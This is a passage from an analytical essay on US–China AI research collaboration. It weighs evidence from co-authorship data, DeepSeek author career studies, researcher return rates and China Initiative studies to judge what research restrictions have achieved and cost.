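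AI seems to have followed the same path. The Wire China reported that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that the US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Gallo and colleagues, by contrast, found raw numbers still rising in 2021. Stanford's AI Index for 2023, which Li and colleagues cite, partly reconciles the two findings. Joint AI publications roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in the final year, so using a different database or counting method can easily change the peak year.

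ASPI takes the fall as evidence that research-security policies are having an effect, but Wagner's *The Securitization of Science* (2026) gives reason for caution. China's papers with foreign co-authors, in all fields, rose from about 140,000 in 2018 to 230,000 in 2025. Their share of China's output fell from 23% to 18% because purely domestic papers rose much faster, from 464,000 to 1.08 million. The share also fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in fields close to military use, including computer science, compared with 8 to 24 points in fields such as nursing and psychology, which is the opposite of the pattern security rules ought to produce.

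Wagner's figures don't refute ASPI, though, because they include partners from every country. If Chinese computer scientists replaced American colleagues with Pakistani ones, the foreign share would stay the same. ASPI looks at the United States separately and allows for growing output, but it can't separate the effect of policy from everything else that happened around 2019, including a pandemic that closed borders a few months later. Studies that compare scientists more and less exposed to the China Initiative are better suited to that.

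Li and colleagues found that only 5% of author pairs at leading machine learning conferences spanned two countries in 2020–24, well below the share in the other four AI subfields. US–China links made up about 8% of machine learning's international ties, compared with 12.4% across all five subfields. Li and colleagues suspect political tension is the cause, but they didn't test this.

The drop also looks suspiciously large. In the same data, the share of machine learning papers with a company co-author fell to 11%, even though Google was among the largest contributors to NeurIPS in those years. Both shares would fall if the database lacked employers for many recent authors, so missing data may explain part of the decline.

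### Which side learns

Knowing who led a research team gives a clue to who taught whom, which a joint paper doesn't record. Wu, Esposito and Evans (2024), in *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science*, used a machine learning model to identify the leaders of nearly 6 million cross-border research teams. In teams that linked the United States and China, the share of leaders who worked in China rose from about 30% in 2010 to 45% in 2023. Wu and colleagues expect the two countries to have equal numbers of leaders in these teams by 2027 or 2028, and before 2030 in AI.

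They also compared each country's share of the leaders with its share of the other team members. On that measure they don't expect China to draw level until after 2087, because it supplies so many of the supporting researchers. If know-how mostly passes from leaders to the people they supervise, the Chinese side is still the one learning more often. That assumption is shaky in AI, where a doctoral student may know more than the professor about keeping a training run stable.

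Both sides can gain from joint work. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) found in *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that joint research had more impact than work the two countries did separately. Wagner's citation data show a similar pattern across science as a whole. Chinese papers with foreign partners were cited at 1.7 to 1.9 times the world average from 2018 to 2022, after adjustment for field and year, while purely domestic papers only reached the average around 2024. Stronger researchers find foreign partners more easily, so collaboration itself may have a smaller effect than these gaps suggest. Still, an American university that counts only what its Chinese partner might gain will overlook its own benefit from a better paper.

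AI capability can reach the United States through Chinese open-weight models without any joint paper. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) searched preprint titles and abstracts for the names of open-weight models. American and Chinese researchers mentioned the Chinese models at broadly similar rates, and researchers at American companies mentioned them too. These counts overstate use somewhat, because researchers may mention a model such as Qwen only for comparison.

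American patents often mention LLaMA, ChatGPT and Claude, but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues think that company lawyers and fear of political scrutiny keep the Chinese names out, and that patents therefore understate how much American companies draw on these models. Timing may also contribute, because patent offices normally publish applications about 18 months after filing, and DeepSeek's R1 came out only in January 2025.

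Patent citations can miss technology transfer. An American company can build a product on Qwen without citing any Chinese patent, and the patents that Fang and colleagues studied end in 2023, before R1 existed. Their finding that Chinese inventors depend more on American work than American inventors do on Chinese work may already be out of date.

### What publication data leave out

Citing a paper doesn't show that a group can do what the paper describes. Many of the groups that struggled to reproduce R1 could cite its paper. Researchers also cite work to be polite or to show where their own fits, and patent examiners add citations to work the inventor may never have read.

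Joint papers don't establish who learned from whom, since a co-author may have contributed the central idea, learned it from the others, or supplied only a dataset. In many counts, a visiting scholar's solo paper can also be classed as "international" if it lists both a home and a host university. A researcher's later career can be better evidence of what they learned, but it takes years to follow.

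Keyword searches may miss some sensitive papers. Wagner compared the wording of computer science papers from 2014–17 and 2019–23. The word "jamming" became about half as common in papers with a Chinese affiliation, while its use worldwide rose almost fivefold. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese sample. Authors may have changed their topics or just their vocabulary. The samples also had only 4,000 to 5,000 Chinese-affiliated papers each, so a rare word could vanish by chance. But an agency that screens abstracts for such words should expect authors to learn which ones to avoid.

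Publication and patent databases also omit classified and commercially secret research, so estimates based on them can miss transfer. Because they don't record collaborations that researchers dropped before writing anything, the estimates can also miss harm that restrictions cause.

For AI, the most serious gap in papers, citations and patents is know-how that nobody writes down. A visitor who learned from DeepSeek's engineers that the clip range was crucial, and a stranger who read it a year later in the revised R1 paper, could publish papers with identical citations. To tell them apart, someone would have to compare how long each took to get the method working. The stranger's progress would also provide the missing counterfactual, since it shows roughly what the visitor could have managed by staying at home.

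## Estimating transfer from researchers' careers

Researchers take what they learned in a foreign laboratory with them when they change jobs, so tracking their careers gives a closer measure of the transfer of tacit knowledge than counting papers does. The best-known such study covers DeepSeek, and its numbers can support both the view that American training supplied the company's best people and the view that China no longer needs such training.

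### How a career study works

The analysts take the names listed as authors on a company's papers, look up each one in the OpenAlex database, and collect every institution listed for that person, year by year. This gives a path, such as from China to the United States and back to China. They treat the country of the latest institution as the person's current location.

The method only roughly measures how long researchers spend in each place. It can count an author as being in the United States for a year because of one paper with a Los Angeles address, even if they only visited for a summer. It also misses jobs that produce no papers, which matters in AI because many company engineers rarely publish. If a professor joins a company where they don't publish, the database may show them at their old university for years.

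### DeepSeek's authors

In their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, Johnston and Zegart studied the 356 researchers credited on seven DeepSeek papers, the latest of which covers its V4 model. They found affiliations for 271 researchers, of whom 145 (53.5%) had only been at Chinese institutions. The 80 with any US affiliation were the most cited group. Of the researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

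The first edition, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), covered five papers. The update used a stricter rule for including authors, so the two editions aren't exactly comparable.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
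| Any US affiliation | 49 (24.4%) | 80 (29.5%) |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Average citations, authors with a US affiliation | 2,168 | 4,108 |

Some of these authors are not researchers. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 authors and credits about a quarter of them with data annotation, business or compliance work. The 31 people named as authors on all seven papers are a better guide to who built the models, and ten of them have only been at Chinese institutions.

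Johnston and Zegart also found that the length of a US stay didn't predict whether someone went home. Most of the thirteen authors who had spent five years or more in the United States returned to China. The 2025 edition gives enough detail to check the earlier version of this finding. Three of the nine long-stay authors (33%) still had a US affiliation, against 12 of the other 40 (30%). The rates are close, but with only nine people in the first group, one different decision would move its rate by 11 percentage points, so the data can't rule out a real effect.

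### Missing people and namesakes

The update has no affiliation for 85 of the 356 authors. The home-grown share would be 41% if none of those 85 had spent their careers in China and 65% if all of them had. The true figure is probably nearer 65%. In the 2025 edition, the ten authors who had a profile but no listed institution averaged 4.4 publications, so they were probably junior. DeepSeek also recruits heavily at Chinese universities.

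OpenAlex also sometimes merges people who share a name, which is a more serious problem. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, reported a record that combined a paper's author with a biomedical researcher. *The myth of the academic superstar* describes database "academics" who are really dozens or even hundreds of people. The risk is especially high for Chinese researchers, because many have the same full name when it is written in Roman letters.

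The 2025 edition shows signs of this. It links DeepSeek's authors to 65 American institutions, about a dozen of which are hospitals, medical schools or drug companies, including Pfizer and Boston Children's Hospital. The list also includes ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. It names Minghua Zhang as an influential long-stay author with more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, which has long employed an atmospheric scientist of that name.

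Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, provides another check. He searched by hand for the biographies of 31 DeepSeek researchers and found educational histories for 22. The Hoover study records Zhenda Xie as spending eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, a society for optics research, but Allen found that Xie had studied only in China and had interned at Microsoft Research Asia. The Hoover study also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, while Allen lists only two degrees, both from Zhejiang University.

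When the database merges a young engineer with an established American scientist of the same name, the engineer's profile gains both a US affiliation and thousands of citations. Such errors would make American ties look more common among DeepSeek authors than they are, and could by themselves make the authors with those ties look like the most accomplished. The 2026 figures have the same weakness unless someone checked the profiles by hand.

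Allen's method can err the other way, because a list of degrees leaves out visits. His own search found a Tsinghua doctoral student who had been a visitor at Stanford. The Hoover study also links Zhihong Shao, a core contributor to R1, to the University of Michigan. His doctorate is from Tsinghua, but he could have spent time in Michigan.

### A vital minority or a home-grown team

The case that American training was vital rests mainly on citation counts. Even accurate counts measure how often other researchers used someone's papers, not what that person contributed to DeepSeek's models. A few highly cited researchers can also raise a group's average. In 2025 the US-affiliated authors' median was 565 citations, about a quarter of their average.

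Evidence about particular contributions favours the home-grown reading. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, an earlier version of Allen's essay, names the 18 core contributors to R1 and gives degrees for 12 of them, all from universities in mainland China or Hong Kong. One of the 12 is Zhibin Gou, who studied at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and then at Tsinghua. Gou proposed R1's large clip ratio, so at least one of R1's crucial settings seems to have come from someone trained in Beijing.

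But DeepSeek has benefited from American research. Allen identified 13 academics who had supervised or worked with members of the team when those members were students. Three of the academics had American doctorates, and four worked or had worked at Microsoft's research arm. Daya Guo, another core contributor to R1, did his doctorate in a joint programme between Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft Research Asia. A career study that sorts people by country can miss this kind of training because the student never has to leave China.

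Neither reading compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If the United States had turned away all 80 authors with American ties, some would have trained in Singapore or at Peking University and joined DeepSeek anyway. Others might have chosen different careers. DeepSeek might have released R1 a few months later, or with no delay at all.

A better test would follow people who wanted to go to the United States and couldn't. Proclamation 10043 created such a group in 2020 by barring graduates of certain Chinese universities. A study could compare AI students from those universities who applied just before the ban with similar students who applied just after it, and see where each group worked and what they built. It would still have to separate the effects of the ban from those of the pandemic, perhaps by comparing both groups with students from universities the ban didn't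 cover.

### How many stay in the United States

Everyone in the sample behind the 70.3% figure had written a paper for a Chinese company, so the figure doesn't measure the share of Chinese researchers who go home after working abroad. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in America and 100 return, ten of whom join one company. If that company's papers also credit two people who stayed in America, 83% of its US-trained authors will be returnees, although only 10% of the whole group went home.

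To estimate a return rate, a study has to start with people in the United States and follow them forward. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 researchers who had first degrees from China, had papers at NeurIPS 2019 and were at US institutions that year. Using LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources, they found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three to other countries.

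This is much better evidence about staying and returning than the DeepSeek data, and its sources can include jobs that produce no papers. But with a sample of only 100, the true share moving to China could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18%, even if the sample had been chosen entirely at random. Sheehan and Zhuang also define US institutions by the location of their headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory could count as having stayed. The study covers people who had reached the United States by 2019, and students who arrived later may behave differently, especially because returns rose across many disciplines after 2018.

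The ten who went to Chinese institutions are disproportionately important because five became professors at leading universities, two took senior roles at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before returning to China. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. If American training made Moonshot possible, Yang alone transferred more AI capability than most of the others combined. But he arrived with an elite Chinese education and might have founded a similar company without leaving. The United States has also benefited from his work, because American start-ups now use Kimi's open weights.

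*Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Stanford HAI, 2025), by the same researchers as the DeepSeek study, urges the United States to put more effort into attracting and keeping talent. The DeepSeek figures alone might lead a policymaker to do the opposite and stop training Chinese students, but the forward-looking data support the recommendation. If the 2019 group is typical, shutting out such researchers would deprive American institutions of nearly nine people for each one it kept from moving to a Chinese institution.

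### What "thirty to one" measures

An October 2026 New York Times report, carried by The Straits Times as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), said that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) went further and described that one researcher as having moved from the United States to China. A reader could easily take this to mean that one Chinese researcher goes home for every 30 who leave.

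The ratio comes from Ma and Yang's study of NeurIPS 2025 authors, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, and measures something else:

$$R = \frac{N_{CU}}{N_{UC}} \approx 30$$

Here $N_{CU}$ is the number of authors with a first degree from China who work in the United States, and $N_{UC}$ is the number with a first degree from the United States who work in China. Both counts are based on where people were in 2025, regardless of when they moved. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022.

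Chinese graduates who go home after an American doctorate don't appear in either number. Yang Zhilin's first degree is Chinese and he works in China, so this method doesn't distinguish him from someone who never left. If 100 such people returned next year, $N_{CU}$ would fall by 100 and $N_{UC}$ wouldn't change. $N_{UC}$ would also include a Chinese citizen who took a first degree at Berkeley and then moved to Beijing.

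The ratio is also high partly because China produces many more of these researchers. In the sample, 57% of authors had a first degree from China and 13% had one from the United States. If both groups were equally likely to work in the other country, the ratio would be 57 to 13, or about 4.4 to 1. At 30 to 1, an author with a Chinese first degree is still about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an author with an American one is to work in China.

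Carnegie's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 appears to be the number working there minus the number who took their first degree there. It would therefore also reflect moves over whole careers rather than one year's migration. About 34% of the 10,280 authors worked in the United States and 13% had taken their first degree there, a difference of roughly 2,160 people.

The share of authors with Chinese first degrees who work in China rose from 37% in the 2019 sample that Sheehan and Zhuang used to 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. A separate analysis by The Economist, reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, also puts the latest figure at nearly 70%. Most of those already in America stayed there, so the rise probably comes mainly from people who never left China. Chinese graduates' share of the authors who work in the United States has also risen,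 by 4 percentage points since 2022. Both shares could rise because China's share of all the authors grew so much.

Counts of where people work also change slowly, so arrivals can fall sharply for several years before the number of Chinese researchers in American laboratories falls much. According to IANS, experts warned that the effects of recent American visa restrictions and research cuts may not show up yet, because many of these authors decided where to study years ago. Stanford's AI Index tracks moves instead, and it shows an 89% drop in AI talent migration to the United States, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

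For now, American companies depend heavily on researchers trained in China. The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Ma. The summary also mentions a leaked list, according to which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. These people took tacit knowledge from Chinese universities to American companies, a transfer that studies of DeepSeek don't count.

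### Other Chinese AI companies

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot or any other leading Chinese developer. DeepSeek may not be representative of them because its hiring is unusual. Liang has said that the team behind its V2 model was entirely local, with nobody who had returned from overseas. A company founded by a returnee may recruit more returnees.

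Such a study wouldn't be hard to do, since many of these companies also list authors on their technical reports. An analyst could draw 50 names at random from each company's research staff and check them by hand against CVs and personal pages. The percentages would be less precise than those from a database of hundreds of researchers, but far fewer people would be matched to the wrong institution, such as a children's hospital.

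### Song-Chun Zhu's move from Los Angeles to Beijing

A career study would record Song-Chun Zhu's path as China, United States, China, with a long American stay, which leaves out much of his career. Zhu grew up in Hubei province, earned a doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and became a professor at UCLA in 2002, where he was a leading researcher in computer vision. In 2020 he moved to Beijing, where he heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, and teaches at Peking University.

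Newsweek reported in November 2023 that Zhu had received at least $30 million in US federal grants. According to its investigation, Pentagon funding continued while he set up a parallel institute near Wuhan, took a position at a Beijing university that does military research, and joined a Chinese talent programme. The institute, in Ezhou, built a large collection of photographs with objects outlined and labelled by hand, and its researchers described the collection in a 2007 paper.

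Zhu gave a different explanation for the move, telling the Guardian in 2025 that China had offered him resources he could never have got in the United States and a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build the system he had in mind. He has long doubted that training larger neural networks on more data will lead to general intelligence, and wants machines that learn from little data and understand cause and effect. Both accounts can be true, since a well-funded professor in the United States can still get a better offer elsewhere.

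The $30 million in research grants is a poor measure of what China gained from Zhu's move to Beijing, because grants also pay for students, staff and equipment. Zhu brought three decades of judgement about which problems to pursue, and experience running a laboratory and training doctoral students. That expertise is valuable, but it probably did little for China's language models because his approach differs so much from DeepSeek's.

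Zhu's parallel posts are more troubling than his move. A professor who runs laboratories in two countries can pass on unpublished work every week, and the university in one country may not know what the laboratory in the other is doing. Newsweek's report doesn't establish that Zhu did this, and prosecutors are not known to have charged him with anything. Under today's disclosure rules, a funder would ask about the Chinese posts and the talent programme before paying. Those questions might have ended his Pentagon funding earlier, but they wouldn't have stopped him from leaving. By his own account, more money for his research might have persuaded him to stay.

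## Judging what restrictions have achieved and cost

Song-Chun Zhu left Los Angeles while the United States was tightening its rules on research with China, but one career can't show whether the rules did more good than harm. Several research teams have compared thousands of scientists before and after the Justice Department's China Initiative. Their studies cover all the sciences, not just AI, but they come closest to measuring how much China and the United States each lose from a restriction.

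### The China Initiative and its academic cases

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage, but only a small share of its cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, according to *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025). Many of the cases involved academics who had not told American funders about Chinese posts or income. By 2022 the government had publicly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022).

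The prosecutions had mixed results. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later, but by then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, went on trial on charges of hiding ties to a Beijing university. The jury couldn't agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. That December a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his links to a university in Wuhan and a Chinese talent programme, and of tax offences. None of the three was charged with passing technology to China.

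The Justice Department ended the Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said that grouping the cases under one name had fed a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently, though he had found no bias in the cases themselves. Xie and colleagues say the change ended the name more than the investigations.

Most of the Initiative's effect on research probably came from fear, since so few academics were taken to court. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of researchers at leading American universities. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16% had unexpectedly ended or suspended a collaboration there. The most common reason, given by 61%, was that they wanted to keep their distance from Chinese colleagues because of the Initiative.

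### What Chinese scientists lost

The Initiative made it harder for Chinese scientists to work with Americans but left their ties to Europe alone. Aghion and colleagues used this difference as a natural experiment. They started with 333,173 researchers in China who appeared in Scopus, a database of scientific publications, and measured how much each one had depended on foreign co-authors from 2008 to 2012,

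$$C_i^g = \sum_l \omega_{il}\,\sigma_l^g$$

where $\omega_{il}$ is the share of researcher $i$'s citations that came from paper $l$, and $\sigma_l^g$ is the share of that paper's authors who worked in region $g$. If half of a researcher's citations came from one paper, and a quarter of its authors were in the United States, that paper adds 0.125 to her American score.

The first group consisted of 23,662 researchers who scored in the top tenth for American co-authors and had no European ones. The comparison group consisted of 17,858 who scored in the top tenth for European co-authors and had no American ones. The team followed both groups from 2013 to 2021, with weights to make them similar in field, seniority and earlier output, and calculated

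$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}})$$

where $T$ is the average for the group with American ties and $E$ the average for the group with European ties. Suppose yearly citations rose from 64 to 70 in the first group and from 64 to 74 in the second. The effect would be −4, even though both groups were doing better than before.

In the actual data, researchers with American ties received about 3.9 fewer citations a year, a 6% drop, and published about 9% fewer papers in top journals (the most-cited 5% in each subject). Their total number of papers fell only slightly. They found as many new co-authors as the comparison group did, but these co-authors had weaker publication records than the Americans they replaced.

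In the study, the group with European ties shows roughly what would have happened without the restrictions, which counts of joint papers can't show. The pandemic affected both groups, so it shouldn't explain the gap between them. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) also found that joint US–China papers began to fall before the pandemic, with no similar drop in papers between China and Europe.

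It also comes closest to measuring what American co-authors contribute. Suppose a paper has four authors, one of them American. If the four contribute equally and the others can't replace the American, they should lose a quarter of a paper when she leaves. But the total loss of top-journal papers was four times the Americans' share of the lost joint work, about what one would expect if none of those papers could have been written without the Americans. Some of this loss may reflect wider trouble in working with other Americans, not just the absence of one co-author.

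The loss also depended on the American co-authors' role. In many sciences the last author heads the laboratory. Chinese researchers who had relied on American last authors published 23% fewer papers in top journals, while those whose American partners were usually middle authors had no measurable decline. This is consistent with know-how passing from the people who direct the work, but the comparison excludes computer science, where author order is a less reliable guide to who led the research.

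Some of these estimates are firmer than others. The two groups' citations were already diverging before 2018, according to the study's own statistical test, so the 6% figure could partly reflect an older trend. The 9% fall in top-journal papers passes that test, but the 23% figure doesn't. A similar study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller loss. Aghion and colleagues object that Li and Wang chose their comparison scientists partly by their output just before 2018. Scientists chosen after unusually good years tend to do worse afterwards, which would hide some of the other group's loss.

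### From one group of scientists to the whole country

The national estimates are much rougher. Between 2017 and 2021, American collaboration fell from 12% to 7% of Chinese scientists' top-journal papers, weighted by each country's share of the authors, while European collaboration stayed at 6%. Aghion and colleagues multiplied the five-point fall by their factor of four to estimate a 20% loss of top-journal papers. For papers of every quality, American collaboration fell by only 1.1 points, and a similar factor gives a loss of about 4%.

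This calculation assumes that all Chinese scientists depended on each American partner as much as the 23,662 did. The measured loss in that group was about 355 top-journal papers a year, or 1% of China's total. Many other Chinese scientists also worked with Americans, so the true figure is probably higher than 1%, but the 20% is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. Even on that estimate, China's output still rose, reaching about 60,000 top-journal papers in 2021 instead of the 72,000 it might have published without the Initiative.

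The loss may have been smaller for AI. Output fell most in fields such as materials science, energy and pharmacology, and the more the United States dominated a field, the more output fell. Chinese researchers now outnumber American ones at NeurIPS, so a Chinese AI group that loses an American partner has more good replacements to choose from than it did in 2018. The study also ranks journals, while much of the best AI research appears at conferences. Repeating it with authors from the main AI conferences would give a better guide for AI policy than any of these estimates.

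### Why another study found no fall in China

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar question and finds no significant fall in the output of scientists in China. It dates the change from 2016, when Donald Trump's first presidential campaign focused heavily on China, and groups the scientists differently.

| | Aghion and colleagues | Flynn and colleagues |
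|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists studied | Had American co-authors | Built mainly on American research |
| Comparison group | Had European co-authors | Built mainly on British research |
| Start of the change | 2018 | 2016 |
| Number of papers | Slight fall | No significant fall |
| Quality of papers | Fewer citations and top-journal papers | Not part of this comparison |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find little or no fall in the number of papers, and the losses in the first are mostly in quality, which the second doesn't compare. They also look at different people, one at scientists who lost American co-authors and the other at scientists who had only read American work. After 2016 it became much harder to work with American scientists, but not much harder to read their papers. If working together passes on know-how that papers leave out, the scientists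 who lost co-authors should suffer more, and the studies show that they did. This doesn't prove the explanation, because the studies' dates and comparison groups also differ.

Flynn and colleagues found that Chinese scientists used American research less. The share of their references going to American papers fell by 4 to 7% compared with the share going to British papers, and by 10 to 12% for recent papers. American scientists cited Chinese work as often as before. Since the Chinese scientists kept publishing at the same rate, they may have found good enough substitutes for the American papers, or heard about fewer of them from colleagues.

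### Fewer students, and fewer who stay

The same study, which followed students through their online CVs, found that between 2016 and 2019 graduate students with Chinese names became 15% less likely to start an American doctorate than other students, and those who did start one became 4% less likely to stay in the country afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. The change also affected ethnically Chinese students who weren't from China, which suggests that hostility mattered as well as formal rules.

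A rough calculation shows what these two changes do together. Xie and colleagues report that about 87% of Chinese graduates with American doctorates in science and engineering have stayed. Out of 100 students, then, 87 would stay and 13 would leave. If only 85 come and the share who stay falls by 4%, to about 83.5%, then

$$85 \times 0.835 \approx 71 \text{ stay}, \qquad 85 - 71 = 14 \text{ leave}$$

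The United States ends up with 16 fewer scientists, while the number who leave with an American doctorate hardly changes. These figures come from different groups of students, and some of those who leave go to Canada or Britain rather than China. But a policy that discourages students from coming and from staying may not reduce the number of trained people who leave.

### What it cost American science

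American scientists also lost partners. Jia and colleagues found that US life scientists who had written papers with Chinese scientists became less productive after the investigations began. According to Aghion and colleagues, the loss per person was about as large as on the Chinese side, although the two estimates cover different fields.

China still probably lost more overall, because about 146,000 Chinese researchers had American co-authors in 2018, while 99,000 American researchers had Chinese ones. The lost papers include work on drugs and batteries that would have been useful to both countries, and nothing in the data suggests that militarily useful research was affected most. A government that cared only about its lead over China might still count China's probably larger loss as a success.

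Scientists of Chinese descent in the United States also suffered. In the October 2024 version of their study, Flynn and colleagues found that these scientists' output fell by 2 to 6% compared with similar colleagues, and that they became 7% more likely to stop publishing. In another version, the drop in output is 8 to 11% and the increase in the likelihood of stopping is 10%. The size of the loss evidently depends on the method, but both versions show a loss among scientists in the United States and none among scientists in China.

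Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Faculty in engineering and computer science were especially likely to say so. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

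The survey was done for an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and frightened scientists were probably more likely to answer it. Scientists who think about leaving may also well stay. The same team used publication records to count scientists who returned to China. By 2018, the number of junior scientists returning each year was four to five times the 2005–10 level, and by 2021 it was five to six times that level in most fields. The rise sped up after the Initiative began, but it had started long before, and the count has no comparison group. Those who returned were still a very small share of Chinese-born scientists in America.

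A newer study, *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covers scientists who stayed. It compared 6,926 US scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were all outside China. After 2018 the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, against 95% of the second, a difference of roughly 200 scientists. These losses were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences.

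Many of the others changed subject, which the team detected by comparing the journals cited in each scientist's new and older papers. Scientists who moved to new topics kept about as much federal funding as their counterparts, while those who stayed with their old topics lost more. But changing subject didn't help scientists of Asian descent, those early in their careers, or those in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and electronic hardware. It also had a drawback for the rest, because papers on a new subject tend to attract fewer citations.

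The funding data can't show whether agencies turned these scientists down or the scientists stopped applying, but the survey suggests that at least some stopped applying. Either way, the United States lost part of the expertise it had paid for, including that of any chip specialists who switched to other subjects.

Wariness of China extends beyond what the rules restrict. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* reports a survey of 1,249 US policymakers and foreign policy experts in which 28% unconditionally supported a research collaboration with China and 68% supported the same collaboration with Germany. Scientists, including those who had worked with Chinese colleagues, also preferred the German collaboration. A new restriction therefore adds to existing caution, and its effect may spread to collaborations it doesn't cover.

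### What a restriction has to show

In November 2026 the Washington think tank Brookings published a debate between experts titled *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* In a paper for the Quincy Institute, Denis Simon and Caroline Wagner argue that China now leads in many areas of science, so with blanket cuts to collaboration the United States would lose access to Chinese research and know less about what China can do. If they are right, officials who restrict collaboration to protect an American lead are relying on outdated assumptions.

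Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer, is more cautious. At a 2025 National Academies workshop, she said collaboration should depend on transparency and reciprocity, because China always works in its own interests and its universities, companies and courts don't act like American ones. She rejects the argument that the United States needs China to make progress on problems such as climate change. But she wants dialogue to continue, so her position supports setting conditions on collaboration more than a general ban.

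Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different collaborations in mind. China's progress in AI makes an American partner easier to replace, which weakens the case for restrictions, but it also makes any contribution to a Chinese military laboratory more dangerous. Asking two questions about a particular restriction is a better way to judge it.

A restriction should block something the other side can't easily get elsewhere. Refusing access to unreleased weights or a large computing cluster may achieve a lot, but stopping a joint paper that will be online next month does little. The quality of the replacement also matters. After American partnerships declined, Chinese researchers strengthened ties with countries including Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, according to The Strategist, ASPI's website. If those partners know less about the subject, the restriction has still achieved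 something, as the weaker replacements in the China Initiative study suggest.

A restriction should also avoid driving away people who have the know-how. Suppose a rule keeps out 100 visitors who would each have taken home a year's worth of experience, but 70 of them learn the same things in Singapore or Beijing. The rule has blocked 30 years' worth of experience. If it also leads three professors with ten years' experience each to move to China, the net gain is zero. These numbers are invented, and years are a crude unit because some know-how is soon out of date, but the example shows how a few departures can cancel the gain. The studies of DeepSeek's staff suggest that a handful of people can matter that much to an AI company.

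The China Initiative was fairly effective at cutting Chinese scientists off from partners they couldn't fully replace, but it was badly targeted. It affected whole fields and frightened scientists who had no connection to any military work. Closing a Chinese military university's account on an American computing network looks much better on both counts, because large amounts of computing power are hard to replace and the closure gives nobody in the United States a reason to leave. Turning down a visitor from a defence laboratory who wants to work on drone guidance also looks worthwhile if the host's know-how is rare.

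The White House budget office's proposed ban on using federal money for research with China would be much harder to justify. It would cover cancer research and pure mathematics as well as military AI, and it would most affect Chinese-born professors, who are more likely to have colleagues in China. As of August, the rule was due to take effect in December 2026, after a stopgap funding law had delayed it, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper was relaying a Washington Post report, which found that about 88% of a sample of 50,000 public comments opposed the rule. Commenters aren't a random sample of scientists, but many of them are the people whose decisions to stay or leave would determine how much harm the rule does.

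If the government goes ahead with the ban, it could at least measure its effects. It could apply the ban at a few agencies first, then check whether their grant holders leave the country or stop applying for grants more often than similar scientists funded by other agencies. To learn what the ban blocks, it could ask American researchers which unpublished methods, data or computing access their Chinese partners would have received, then check how soon those partners got the same thing from someone else.
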